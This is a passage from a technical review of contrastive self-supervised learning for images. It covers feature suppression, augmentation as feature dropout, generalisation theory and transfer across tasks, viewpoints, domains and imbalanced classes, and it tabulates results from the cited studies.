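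In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of information in simulations. They let half of ten factors vary more between views than the other half. InfoNCE recovered the stable half but almost none of the variable half ($R^2$ near 0). Their remedy, AnInfoNCE, learns a separate weight for each output dimension, so its similarity measure can penalize changes in some dimensions less than in others. They proved that AnInfoNCE recovers all the factors, up to rotations among those that vary equally, and it did so in the simulations.

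On photographs, the remedy recovered more information and made classification worse. Since the true factors are unknown, Rusak and colleagues trained probes to detect the augmentations, for instance whether an image had become brighter, and used the average accuracy as a stand-in. These 2024 results are for the encoder's representation, in per cent:

| Dataset | Loss | Classes | Detecting augmentations (chance is 50) |
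|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 79.3 |

The trade-off between recovering the factors and classifying accurately came from the augmentations. On rendered scenes, when the renderer changed the factors directly, InfoNCE and AnInfoNCE both classified objects perfectly, and AnInfoNCE recovered more of the factors. When ordinary augmentations produced the views, AnInfoNCE still recovered more, but its accuracy fell to 84% while InfoNCE stayed at 100%. With any single augmentation, the trade-off disappeared. However, a single augmentation isn't enough for photographs. With colour changes alone, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90.9% to 48.6%.

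Rusak and colleagues also examined the shape of the differences between views. They used a generative model of handwritten digits to map augmented digits back to latent factors. The views paired with a given digit didn't form the single cloud around it that the theorems assume, and in some cases they formed two separate clouds. No proof the researchers knew of covers this case.

Later work has relaxed some assumptions, but the weaker versions are no easier to check. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that individual factors can be recovered when the pairs come from actions that change them in sufficiently varied ways, but acknowledges that such conditions are hard to verify on real data because the latent process is hidden. Klindt and colleagues likewise acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the factors are Gaussian. They argue that the factors that matter for a task are often sums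 of many small influences, and such sums tend to be Gaussian, but they say this argument is not evidence.

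## Why are some features lost that no augmentation altered?

The recovery theorems explain why training can lose factors that augmentations change a lot, but a network can also lose a feature that no augmentation changed. In the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues, for example, a network trained with crops alone mostly lost the object's class.

An encoder can fail to learn a feature that no augmentation altered, which researchers call feature suppression. If it can already tell samples apart by an easier feature, it gains little by learning the harder one.

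Suppose a batch has 1,024 pictures, which gives each anchor 2,046 negatives, and every picture contains an easily read code that augmentations don't change. A 5-bit code has 32 possible values, so about 64 negatives share the anchor's value, and the encoder needs other features to rule them out. A 15-bit code has 32,768 possible values, so on average only 0.06 negatives share the anchor's value. The code then identifies the anchor's partner almost every time, and learning what the picture shows barely lowers the loss further.

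Photographs contain such codes. Two crops of one photograph usually share its mix of colours, and SimCLR's representations are much worse without colour distortion.

### Digits, photographs and random bits

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets in which they could control the easy feature. In one, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph before augmenting it. As they used more distinct digits, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation recognised the digits better and the photographed objects worse. A network trained on the object labels recognised the objects about equally well however many digits they used, so the digits weren't hiding the objects.

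In another dataset, each image contained two digits on a black canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The only augmentation was cropping and resizing. These are a linear probe's accuracies on the small digit, in per cent:

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
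| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout. The small digit was the same size in every column, so its size alone can't explain the loss. Crowding doesn't explain it either, because SimCLR did just as well when the training images contained eight digits of equal size.

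In the third dataset, each image had added channels that encoded a random number in binary. The bits were the same at every pixel, and the augmentations didn't alter them. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the photograph completely. Changing the loss, the batch size or the store of negatives didn't prevent this, and in a preliminary test BYOL, which uses no negatives, was also affected. Larger batches help a little, but each extra bit doubles the batch size needed, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

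The networks here were ResNets, the same kind that did not use Saunshi and colleagues' hash pixels. A ResNet can evidently use bits that fill whole channels much more easily than a code in 16 scattered pixels, so which features suppress others depends partly on the architecture.

The extra bits did far less damage to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed code. This may be because the network needs information about the picture to rebuild it, however many bits are added. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images aren't fully realistic and that competing features are very hard to control in ordinary photographs.

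### The lowest loss with a feature missing

Minimising the loss more thoroughly wouldn't necessarily preserve these features. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that for every feature, one encoder with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss suppresses it and another distinguishes it. They say that an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values never give the same output.

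The proof assumes unlimited negatives, independent features and no views shared between samples. It also assumes that each feature is evenly spread over a sphere with the same dimension as the encoder's output space. Under these assumptions, the encoder can output one feature and ignore the others. Its outputs then have perfect alignment and uniformity, which minimizes the loss. Outputting a different feature would also minimize it.

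Suppose the hearts vary only in hue and in the direction they point, both angles, and the augmentation changes neither. If the outputs lie on a circle and the temperature is 0.5, an encoder that outputs only the hue has a loss of −1.18, the lowest possible, and so does one that outputs only the direction.

The result depends on one feature being able to fill the output space. With four outputs, an encoder can give each angle its own circle and reach a loss of −1.53, while one that maps the hue alone to a plain circle stays at −1.18. But training may still not produce an encoder that learns both angles, because a sufficiently contorted function of the hue alone can spread outputs evenly over a sphere of any dimension.

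Robinson and colleagues looked for the effect in trained networks. Their Trifeature images vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. They left out colour augmentations so that colour was preserved. Across 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings, those with lower loss tended to have lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. On photographs overlaid with digits, encoders with lower loss tended to be better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects, though that comparison included only seven encoders.

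### Harder comparisons and their price

If easy comparisons cause suppression, harder ones should reduce it. Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature, which concentrates the repulsion on similar negatives, and separately selected more negatives that resemble the anchor. Each change made the learned representations capture shape and texture better but colour worse.

A second theorem explains this. If the anchor and all its negatives share a feature, such as hue, hue can't help distinguish the positive from the negatives. The encoder with the lowest loss then spreads the hearts of each hue evenly over the sphere, so its output carries no information about hue. Hard negatives tend to share the features the encoder already represents well, so concentrating on them teaches new features and suppresses the old ones.

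Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes comparisons harder without holding any particular feature fixed. It works on the outputs. If $v$ is the anchor's output, the method moves the positive's output away from the anchor, to $v^+ - \varepsilon v$, and moves each negative's output towards it, to $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$. Since $v$ has length 1, these moves change each similarity by exactly $\varepsilon$, and the loss becomes

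$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the earlier example with two pictures, the ordinary loss was 0.27, and the modified loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 0.38. An encoder that already separates the samples by colour can therefore reduce its loss by more if it finds another difference between them.

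On Trifeature, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On the 100-category subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the $R^2$ for predicting a measure of breathing capacity from 0.566 to 0.615, though some gains on other outcomes were not statistically significant. When digits competed with photographs, it helped the suppressed objects only slightly. Because the method alters outputs instead of images, it isn't suited to removing shortcuts in individual pixels, and it doesn't show which features it modified.

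### Small weights and too few outputs

If some encoders with the lowest loss keep a feature and others drop it, whether the feature is lost depends on which encoder training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* for linear encoders trained with the spectral contrastive loss. In their data model, each sample combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. The augmentation changes only the noise.

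The theorem concerns an encoder with $p$ outputs, where $p$ is at most the number of features. It compares the variances of all the features across samples, along with an entry of 1 for the encoder's constant term. If the class's variance isn't among the $p$ largest entries, some lowest-loss encoders still represent the class, but the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights doesn't respond to it.

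Suppose the variances are 1.0 for fluffiness, 0.8 for grass or forest, 0.64 for dog or cat and 0.3 for day or night. With three outputs, the encoder with the smallest weights keeps the constant, fluffiness, and whether the background is grass or forest, so its outputs don't distinguish dogs from cats. A fourth output would distinguish them.

In simulations, gradient descent dropped the class once the variance of an irrelevant feature exceeded that of the class, as the theorem predicts. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent generally prefers small weights for losses of this kind, but this is still an open question.

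The theorem suggests using more outputs. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues added a single random bit to CIFAR-100 images and trained ResNets of different widths. Accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 11.7% at width 4 to 34.1% at width 64 and 38.5% at width 128. A wider ResNet has more outputs, but it also has more capacity throughout, so the extra outputs may not account for the whole gain.

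Extra outputs don't always help. In one case, there are so many irrelevant features that every training sample has its own, and the augmentation leaves these intact while slightly disturbing the class. Xue and colleagues proved that the encoder with the smallest weights then doesn't represent the class, however many outputs it has. This fits earlier experiments on handwritten digits with a different photograph behind each one. Without colour distortion, the background colours suppressed the digits, and a larger output didn't solve the problem. An augmentation that disrupts the easy feature would help.

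### Augmentations that damage labels

In *Feature Dropout* (2023), Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argued that standard augmentations distort features that later tasks need, contrary to the common view that a good augmentation preserves those features and varies everything else. For example, SimCLR distorts hue, which helps to identify bird species, and brightness, which helps to tell the time of day. Researchers could get invariance to colour by converting every picture to greyscale, but they don't, because colour is useful for many tasks.

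They propose instead that augmentations work as feature dropout, sometimes destroying the easy feature so that it doesn't suppress the others. To test this, they overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, digits or letters, and removed the overlay from a controlled share of the training views. The more often they removed it, the better the encoder learned the photographed object. Over part of the range of removal rates, it learned both the object and the overlay well.

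They also tested viewmaker networks, which learn to produce augmentations. A viewmaker adds a limited perturbation to each image, and it trains against the encoder to make matching the two views as hard as possible. It learned to scribble over the digits and to draw extra letters on top of the real ones. These are the linear-probe accuracies, in per cent:

| Overlay | Object, SimCLR augmentations | Object, viewmaker | Overlay, SimCLR augmentations | Overlay, viewmaker |
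|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Shape | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

The viewmaker did slightly worse on plain photographs, so it isn't always a better source of augmentations. It helped with shapes and digits, where an easy feature competed with the object, but not with objects under letters. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.509 on photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, compared with 0.334 for SimCLR's augmentations.

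The strongest evidence comes from a version of the viewmaker that couldn't alter the overlay. With this version, object accuracy fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits and from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters. Accuracy at recognising the letters themselves also fell, from 96.9% to 71.8%, even though they were protected. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the letter's colour, now intact, may have suppressed the encoder's learning of which letter it was.

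They also proved a version of the effect for a linear encoder with one output per feature. Let $\alpha_k$ be the correlation of feature $k$ between the two views. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights that the encoder uses for the feature and $\mu_k$ the feature's true direction. The error of the best linear classifier for the sign of the feature is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{|\mu_k\cdot\theta_k|}{\lVert\theta_k\rVert},$$

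which is 50% if the weights are perpendicular to the true direction and 0% if they line up with it. The theorem says that adding noise to one feature, which lowers its correlation between views, makes the next step of gradient descent reduce the expected angle further for the other features. It requires that the noisy feature is already partly learned, that the others aren't yet well learned, and that the weights are small.

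The training signal for every feature is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct match. If an easy feature has already raised $p$ to 0.98, the signal for every other feature is scaled by about 0.02. If noise in the easy feature lowers $p$ to 0.7, that factor rises to 0.3, fifteen times as large. The theorem covers only one step at a time, but in simulations of whole training runs, adding noise to 50 dominant features partway through also sped up the learning of a weak feature, with little harm to the dominant ones.

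This contradicts the view that augmentations only remove nuisance factors, which predicts that damaging a feature hurts the tasks that depend on it and does not help features the augmentation leaves unchanged. In these experiments, the damaged feature often stayed in the representation, and the other features benefited most. The same mechanism may explain why adding colour distortion to crops restored the object's class in the representations learned from von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes. It also fits the diversity condition. The damage has to be partial, though, or the encoder would lose the damaged feature.

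### Tests since 2025

Newer work mostly confirms the problem and proposes other loss functions. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on the proof by Robinson and colleagues and argues that unbalanced optimal transport, a more flexible way of matching distributions, reduces suppression. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) extends the idea to audio, where what an encoder learns depends more on the feature that separates its training items than on how many there are. Suppression may also affect models trained on pairs of images and captions. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to the finding that CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, gives very similar representations to images with different meanings.

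*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines suppression more strictly than Robinson and colleagues do. An encoder suppresses a feature if no linear function of its outputs reproduces the feature exactly, even if the outputs encode the feature nonlinearly. The paper's loss rewards a large spread between pictures relative to the spread between views of the same picture, measured across all output dimensions together.

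They tested it on simulated points in 18 dimensions, where two dimensions formed a pair of C-shaped classes and the other 16 were noise. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% accuracy on SimCLR's outputs, close to the 50% of random guessing, and 85.3% on theirs. They report only one run.

They then trained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to diagnose a rare leukaemia. On 24 new patients, their method classified 18 correctly, VICReg 17, and SimCLR, SimSiam, BYOL and DINO 16 each. A gap of one or two patients is too small to rank the methods.

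## What tasks and data do these representations generalise to?

An encoder can help with a later task only if it has kept features that the task needs. Theorists have worked out when a simple classifier on the representation must succeed. Experiments since 2020 have tested encoders on new tasks, new viewpoints, new kinds of image, and data in which some classes are rare.

### Tasks that the augmentations leave alone

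In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) ask what properties an ideal encoder has, regardless of how it is trained. They treat two inputs as equivalent if augmentation links them, which sorts all inputs into $K$ equivalence classes. They consider every task whose correct label is constant within each class.

An encoder is sample-optimal if it meets two demands. For each of these tasks, some linear probe makes no errors. Among the encoders that achieve this, a probe trained on $n$ labelled examples must also have the lowest possible expected error for every $n$, in the worst case over tasks and over probes that fit the examples equally well. Dubois and colleagues proved that an encoder is sample-optimal if and only if:

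- a linear probe can tell from the representation which equivalence class an input belongs to;
- the encoder is exactly invariant;
- the representations span at least $K-1$ dimensions.

The dimension condition is needed because a probe must handle every grouping of the classes. If cats, dogs, oranges and lemons sit at the corners of a square, with the two animals diagonally opposite each other, no straight line separates the animals from the fruit. In three dimensions, the four classes can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any group of them from the rest.

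If the classes are equally common, the worst-case error is

$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)^n,$$

the probability that none of the labelled examples came from the test input's class. Suppose the coloured object has three shapes and six sizes, and augmentation changes its hue and position. That makes 18 classes, and 100 labelled pictures bring the worst-case error down to 0.3%. If augmentation left hue alone and there were ten hues, there would be 180 classes and the error would be 57%. Stronger augmentation therefore saves labels, but it also shortens the list of tasks that the guarantee covers, since the first encoder can't solve any task that depends on hue.

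In 2022 experiments on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, stronger augmentations made probes more accurate for a given number of labels. Widening the representation from 512 to 2,048 numbers raised accuracy from 45.8% to 47.6%.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is all-or-nothing. It assumes unlimited unlabelled data, an encoder that can compute any function, and augmentations that either preserve the label or don't. Real crops break the last assumption when they make a dog look like a ship.

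### A perfect probe without the manifold

The theorem also shows that a probe's score may reveal little about geometry. One ideal arrangement puts the equivalence classes at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, so they are all equally far apart. With hearts of six sizes, the smallest heart is as far from the next size up as from the largest. Swapping the sizes among the corners leaves the encoder just as optimal, so an optimal encoder can fail completely in the neighbourhood sense.

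A linear probe can still read the size exactly, because the six corners of the simplex span five dimensions and a linear function can take any six values on them. But the probe needs a labelled heart of every size to do this. If the encoder output the size itself, two labelled hearts of different sizes would be enough to fit a line and predict the other four sizes. A high score from a probe with plenty of labels therefore shows that the information is present. If the probe also scored well on sizes left out of its training, that would be evidence about the shape of the manifold.

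The simplex is ideal because the theory's tasks include every possible grouping, even "sizes one, four and five against the rest". Dubois and colleagues note that only some of these tasks are meaningful, and that a different representation would be best for those.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that networks trained with labels can make identical predictions from representations with quite different invariances. Adding extra coordinates that the final layer ignored left every prediction unchanged, but on STL-10 it raised the representation's measured sensitivity to colour changes by 0.23 and its sensitivity to cropping by about as much.

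### Bounding the error from the augmentations

*Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) measures how well augmentation brings together the pictures in each of the task's classes. It defines the augmented distance between two pictures as the distance between their closest augmented views. An augmentation is a $(\sigma,\delta)$-augmentation if each class has a main part that contains at least a share $\sigma$ of the class's pictures, and any two pictures in that part are within augmented distance $\delta$ of each other. A large $\sigma$ and a small $\delta$ mean that the augmented data are concentrated.

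The classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest centre $\mu_k$ in the representation. Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the share of pictures with two views whose outputs lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart, which measures failures of alignment. Let the outputs have length $r$, and let $L$ limit how fast the encoder's output can change. If every pair of class centres satisfies

$$\mu_k\cdot\mu_\ell < r^2\left(1-\rho-\sqrt{2\rho}-\tfrac12\Delta\right),$$

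$$\rho = 2(1-\sigma)+\frac{R_\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}+\sigma\,\frac{L\delta+2\varepsilon}{r},$$

then the error is at most $(1-\sigma)+R_\varepsilon$. Here $p_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class, and $\Delta = 1-\min_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2/r^2$ is small when classes are compact.

With ten equal classes and $r=1$, $\sigma=0.99$, $R_\varepsilon=0.001$, $L\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, $\rho$ is 0.05. The error is then at most 1.1% if the centres' pairwise inner products are below about 0.63, or slightly less once $\Delta$ is included. This condition soon becomes impossible to meet as $\sigma$ falls. Ten centres can't all have pairwise inner products below $-1/9$, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.84 for the theorem to apply.

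The theorem also assumes that pictures from different classes never share a view. Under that assumption, adding augmentations can only improve concentration, so the theory does not allow for augmentation that is too strong. But Zhang and colleagues found that very small crops mostly linked pictures of different classes.

Within the usual range, the 2021 experiments fit the theory. SimCLR reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation, 83.5% without flips and colour distortion, and 63.2% without greyscaling as well. Of the ten pairs of augmentations, cropping with colour distortion gave the sharpest concentration and the highest accuracy.

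Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, replaced such assumptions with a single quantity. The internal discrepancy is the average distance between the mean output of a picture's views and the centre of its class:

$$\mathrm{Disc}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in c}\,\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{x^+}f(x^+)-\mu_c\big\rVert.$$

Up to constants, the later supervised loss is at most the sum of the contrastive loss, this discrepancy and an error from finite data. Under the conditions of Huang and colleagues, the discrepancy is at most $\sigma^2(L\delta+2\varepsilon)+2r(1-\sigma^2)$, which is 0.06 in the example and 0.73 if $\sigma$ falls to 0.8. The newer bound therefore weakens gradually where the older one stops applying. However, computing the discrepancy requires class labels, so it is more useful for explaining why an encoder did well on a task than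 for predicting success on a new one.

### New tasks

Both theories assume a task that suits the augmentations. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, tested what happens when the task doesn't suit them. They trained three networks on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. They used only crops and flips for the "spatial" network, only colour changes, greyscaling and blur for the "appearance" network, and all of these for the default network.

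Each network became invariant to more than its own augmentations. No network saw rotated pictures in training, yet the cosine similarity between a picture's features before and after rotation was 0.70 for the spatial network and 0.09 for the appearance network. For hue changes, it was 0.42 for the spatial network and 0.99 for the appearance network. The pattern partly held for real photographs. Between photographs of the same object from different viewpoints, similarity was 0.88 for the spatial network, 0.77 for the default network and 0.64 for the appearance network.

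They then fitted linear models to the frozen features. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and $R^2$ for the rest, which ask for the positions of facial landmarks or body joints:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 objects | Flower species | 300W faces | CelebA faces | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
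| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Three default networks joined | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| All three kinds joined | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The conflict is clearest for flowers and faces. Invariance to colour makes flower species much harder to recognise, and invariance to position makes facial landmarks much harder to locate. The evidence for body pose is weaker, since the default network beat both specialised networks. Ericsson and Gouk recommend joining the features of all three networks, but on CelebA most of the gain came from having more features, because joining three default networks worked almost as well.

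The networks often still held some of the lost information. On the rendered scenes that von Kügelgen and colleagues had used, a nonlinear regression recovered the object's horizontal position from the spatial network with an $R^2$ of 0.89, against 0.94 from the appearance network. The spotlight's colour was harder to recover from the appearance network, with an $R^2$ of 0.22 against 0.91 from the spatial one. So the landmark scores measure what a linear model can extract and understate what the encoder retains.

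Newer work supports the main finding. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) found that DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo predicted rotations worse than MAE and I-JEPA, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. On tasks where invariance helps, MAE and I-JEPA were no better than the augmentation-based methods and sometimes worse. MAE and I-JEPA also used larger networks or more data, so the training method isn't the only difference. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) added augmentations one at a time to a network trained on microscope images. The first few helped a lot, later ones added little, and the best combination depended on how the researchers evaluated the features. According to a review, *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*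 (2025), different tasks may need very different augmentations, and theorists understand little about the details.

### New viewpoints and new objects

Recognising a chair from behind, or a chair of an unfamiliar design, requires a kind of invariance that no standard augmentation supplies. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured how much of it encoders acquire anyway. For each class, they picked the ten units in the network that responded most consistently while one property varied. They scored how often those units fired, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the results for networks trained on ImageNet, where PIRL is a contrastive method with especially aggressive cropping:

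| What varied | Trained with labels | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object was hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Which object of a category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
| Object and viewpoint together | 70.2 | 67.4 | 57.0 |

The contrastive networks handled partly hidden objects better, as one would expect from training on crops, but scored about four points lower on changes in viewpoint. On different objects of the same category, which the loss treats as negatives, MoCo-v2 was behind by a similar margin and PIRL by 13 points.

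The viewpoint result depends on the measure. Ericsson and Gouk used the same collection of objects photographed on a turntable and found that MoCo-v2's features were more similar across viewpoints than those of a network trained with labels (0.77 against 0.64). They averaged over the whole representation, whereas Purushwalkam and Gupta's score uses only the best units for each class and is higher when those units also distinguish between classes.

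To measure how much cropping harms learning when pictures contain several objects, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and separately on the same number of single objects cut out of those scenes. The network trained on cut-out objects had a higher mean average precision on test images of single objects, 75.3 against 71.9. On full scenes its precision was lower, 59.6 against 64.4, perhaps because recognising one object helps to identify others that usually appear with it. The augmentation graph accounts for the better result on single objects, because crops of one object rarely link different classes.

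They also tried pairs from video, matching an image region with the same region at least 40 frames later. Such pairs follow an object along its manifold, much as the airplane photographs of Hadsell and colleagues did. The viewpoint score rose from 81.6 to 85.0, and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 30.3% to 36.5%.

Later encoders have narrowed the viewpoint gap and reversed one ranking. *DINOv3* (2025) tests how well models match points on an object across views. DINOv3 found 64.4% of the matches and DINOv2 found 60.1%, while models trained on images with captions did much worse. For matches between different objects of one category, the two self-supervised models reached 58.7% and 56.1%. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models of the DINO family also had the most stable features under changes of viewpoint, although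 they weren't trained for this. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images and has an additional loss that stabilises local features, so these results don't show that invariance to augmentation caused the improvement.

Training on real changes of viewpoint still helps. The small model in *DINOcular* (2026), which learned from several views of each scene, beat a larger DINOv3 model at matching points across indoor scenes, and the benefit was clearest when the viewpoint changed a lot. Its advantage may come partly from depth information.

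Results also depend on which layer researchers probe. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested whether features reveal that two pictures show the same object, rotated. For photorealistic scenes, the early and middle layers held this information, but most models lost it towards the final layers, with DINOv3 as the exception. The models that lost it included networks trained with labels, so invariance training can't be the only cause.

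### New domains

Suppose the labelled images are sketches and the task is to classify photographs. The older approach trains a network to make the two domains indistinguishable. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead pretrained on unlabelled images from both domains and then fine-tuned on the labelled sketches. They explain this approach using an augmentation graph with four groups of images: clock sketches, clock photographs, butterfly sketches and butterfly photographs.

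In this example, a clock sketch's positive partner is another clock sketch with probability 0.6, a clock photograph with probability 0.2, a butterfly sketch with probability 0.15 and a butterfly photograph with probability 0.05. The other groups follow the same pattern. These probabilities give the "linked" eigenvalues below. For the "unlinked" eigenvalues, the probabilities change to 0.05 for a clock photograph, 0.25 for a butterfly sketch and 0.1 for a butterfly photograph, so a clock sketch rarely has a clock photograph as its partner.

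| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Linked | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1 | 1 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An encoder with three outputs keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In the linked case, it keeps class and domain as separate directions. Only class varies among the sketches, so a classifier trained on them relies on the class direction and labels every photograph correctly. In the unlinked case, the encoder keeps the mixed pattern, which separates the sketch classes perfectly but reverses the classes for photographs, so the classifier labels every photograph incorrectly.

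Shen and colleagues proved a version for many classes, which requires that augmentation is most likely to change neither class nor domain and least likely to change both. The error on the new domain then shrinks as the number of images grows, even though a linear classifier can still tell the domains apart.

Their experiments used mostly SwAV, which trains two views of a picture to agree on a cluster. These are the accuracies on the unlabelled domain, in per cent:

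| Benchmark | Labelled domain only | Best adaptation method compared | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (12 pairs of styles) | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

On DomainNet, a classifier identified an image's domain with 8% error from SwAV's features, compared with 14% from those of a method designed to hide the domain. The estimated links between groups explained 78% of the variation in accuracy across pairs of domains. Removing the images that best connected the domains lowered accuracy by 4 to 16 points, more than removing random images did. The directions for class and domain were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.02. But the class directions learned separately in the two domains had a similarity of only 0.19 on DomainNet, so class and domain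 are separated much less cleanly than in the four-group example.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) also found that pretraining links images of a class across styles. It scored how well the features connect domains, with lower scores meaning better connected. Pretrained features scored 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.49 on another, compared with 1.37 and 2.85 after ordinary supervised training. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) returns to the older idea of merging domains, training the encoder to remove domain information during contrastive pretraining, so whether to merge domains remains open.

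Shen and colleagues let the encoder see unlabelled images from the new domain, and transfer is less reliable without those images. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) took an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how far the corruption moved the class averages in the representation.

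### Rare and common classes

Most benchmarks contain about equally many pictures of each class, which benefits methods that spread outputs evenly. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that VICReg, SwAV, the related method MSN and, under further assumptions, SimCLR behave like variants of K-means, a clustering algorithm that works best when clusters are about equally large. Suppose 90% of the pictures show hearts and 10% squares, while half of each are small and half large. If an encoder has room for only one yes-or-no feature, the feature's entropy is 0.33 nats if it encodes shape and 0.69 nats if it encodes size. The spreading term therefore favours size, even if the later task needs shape.

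To test this, they trained on ImageNet with two ways of filling each batch. One drew from 960 classes. The other drew from only eight for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN, while keeping every picture's overall chance of selection the same. The numbers below are the changes, in percentage points, from switching to the second way:

| Method | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist) | CIFAR-100 | Depth in rendered scenes |
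|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 | +0.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 | +0.7 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 | +1.9 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

Data2vec and MAE, which have no term that spreads out a batch, barely changed. The others lost information about classes but not about depth, so the damage depends on the task. Batches with two classes are an extreme case, chosen to expose the mechanism.

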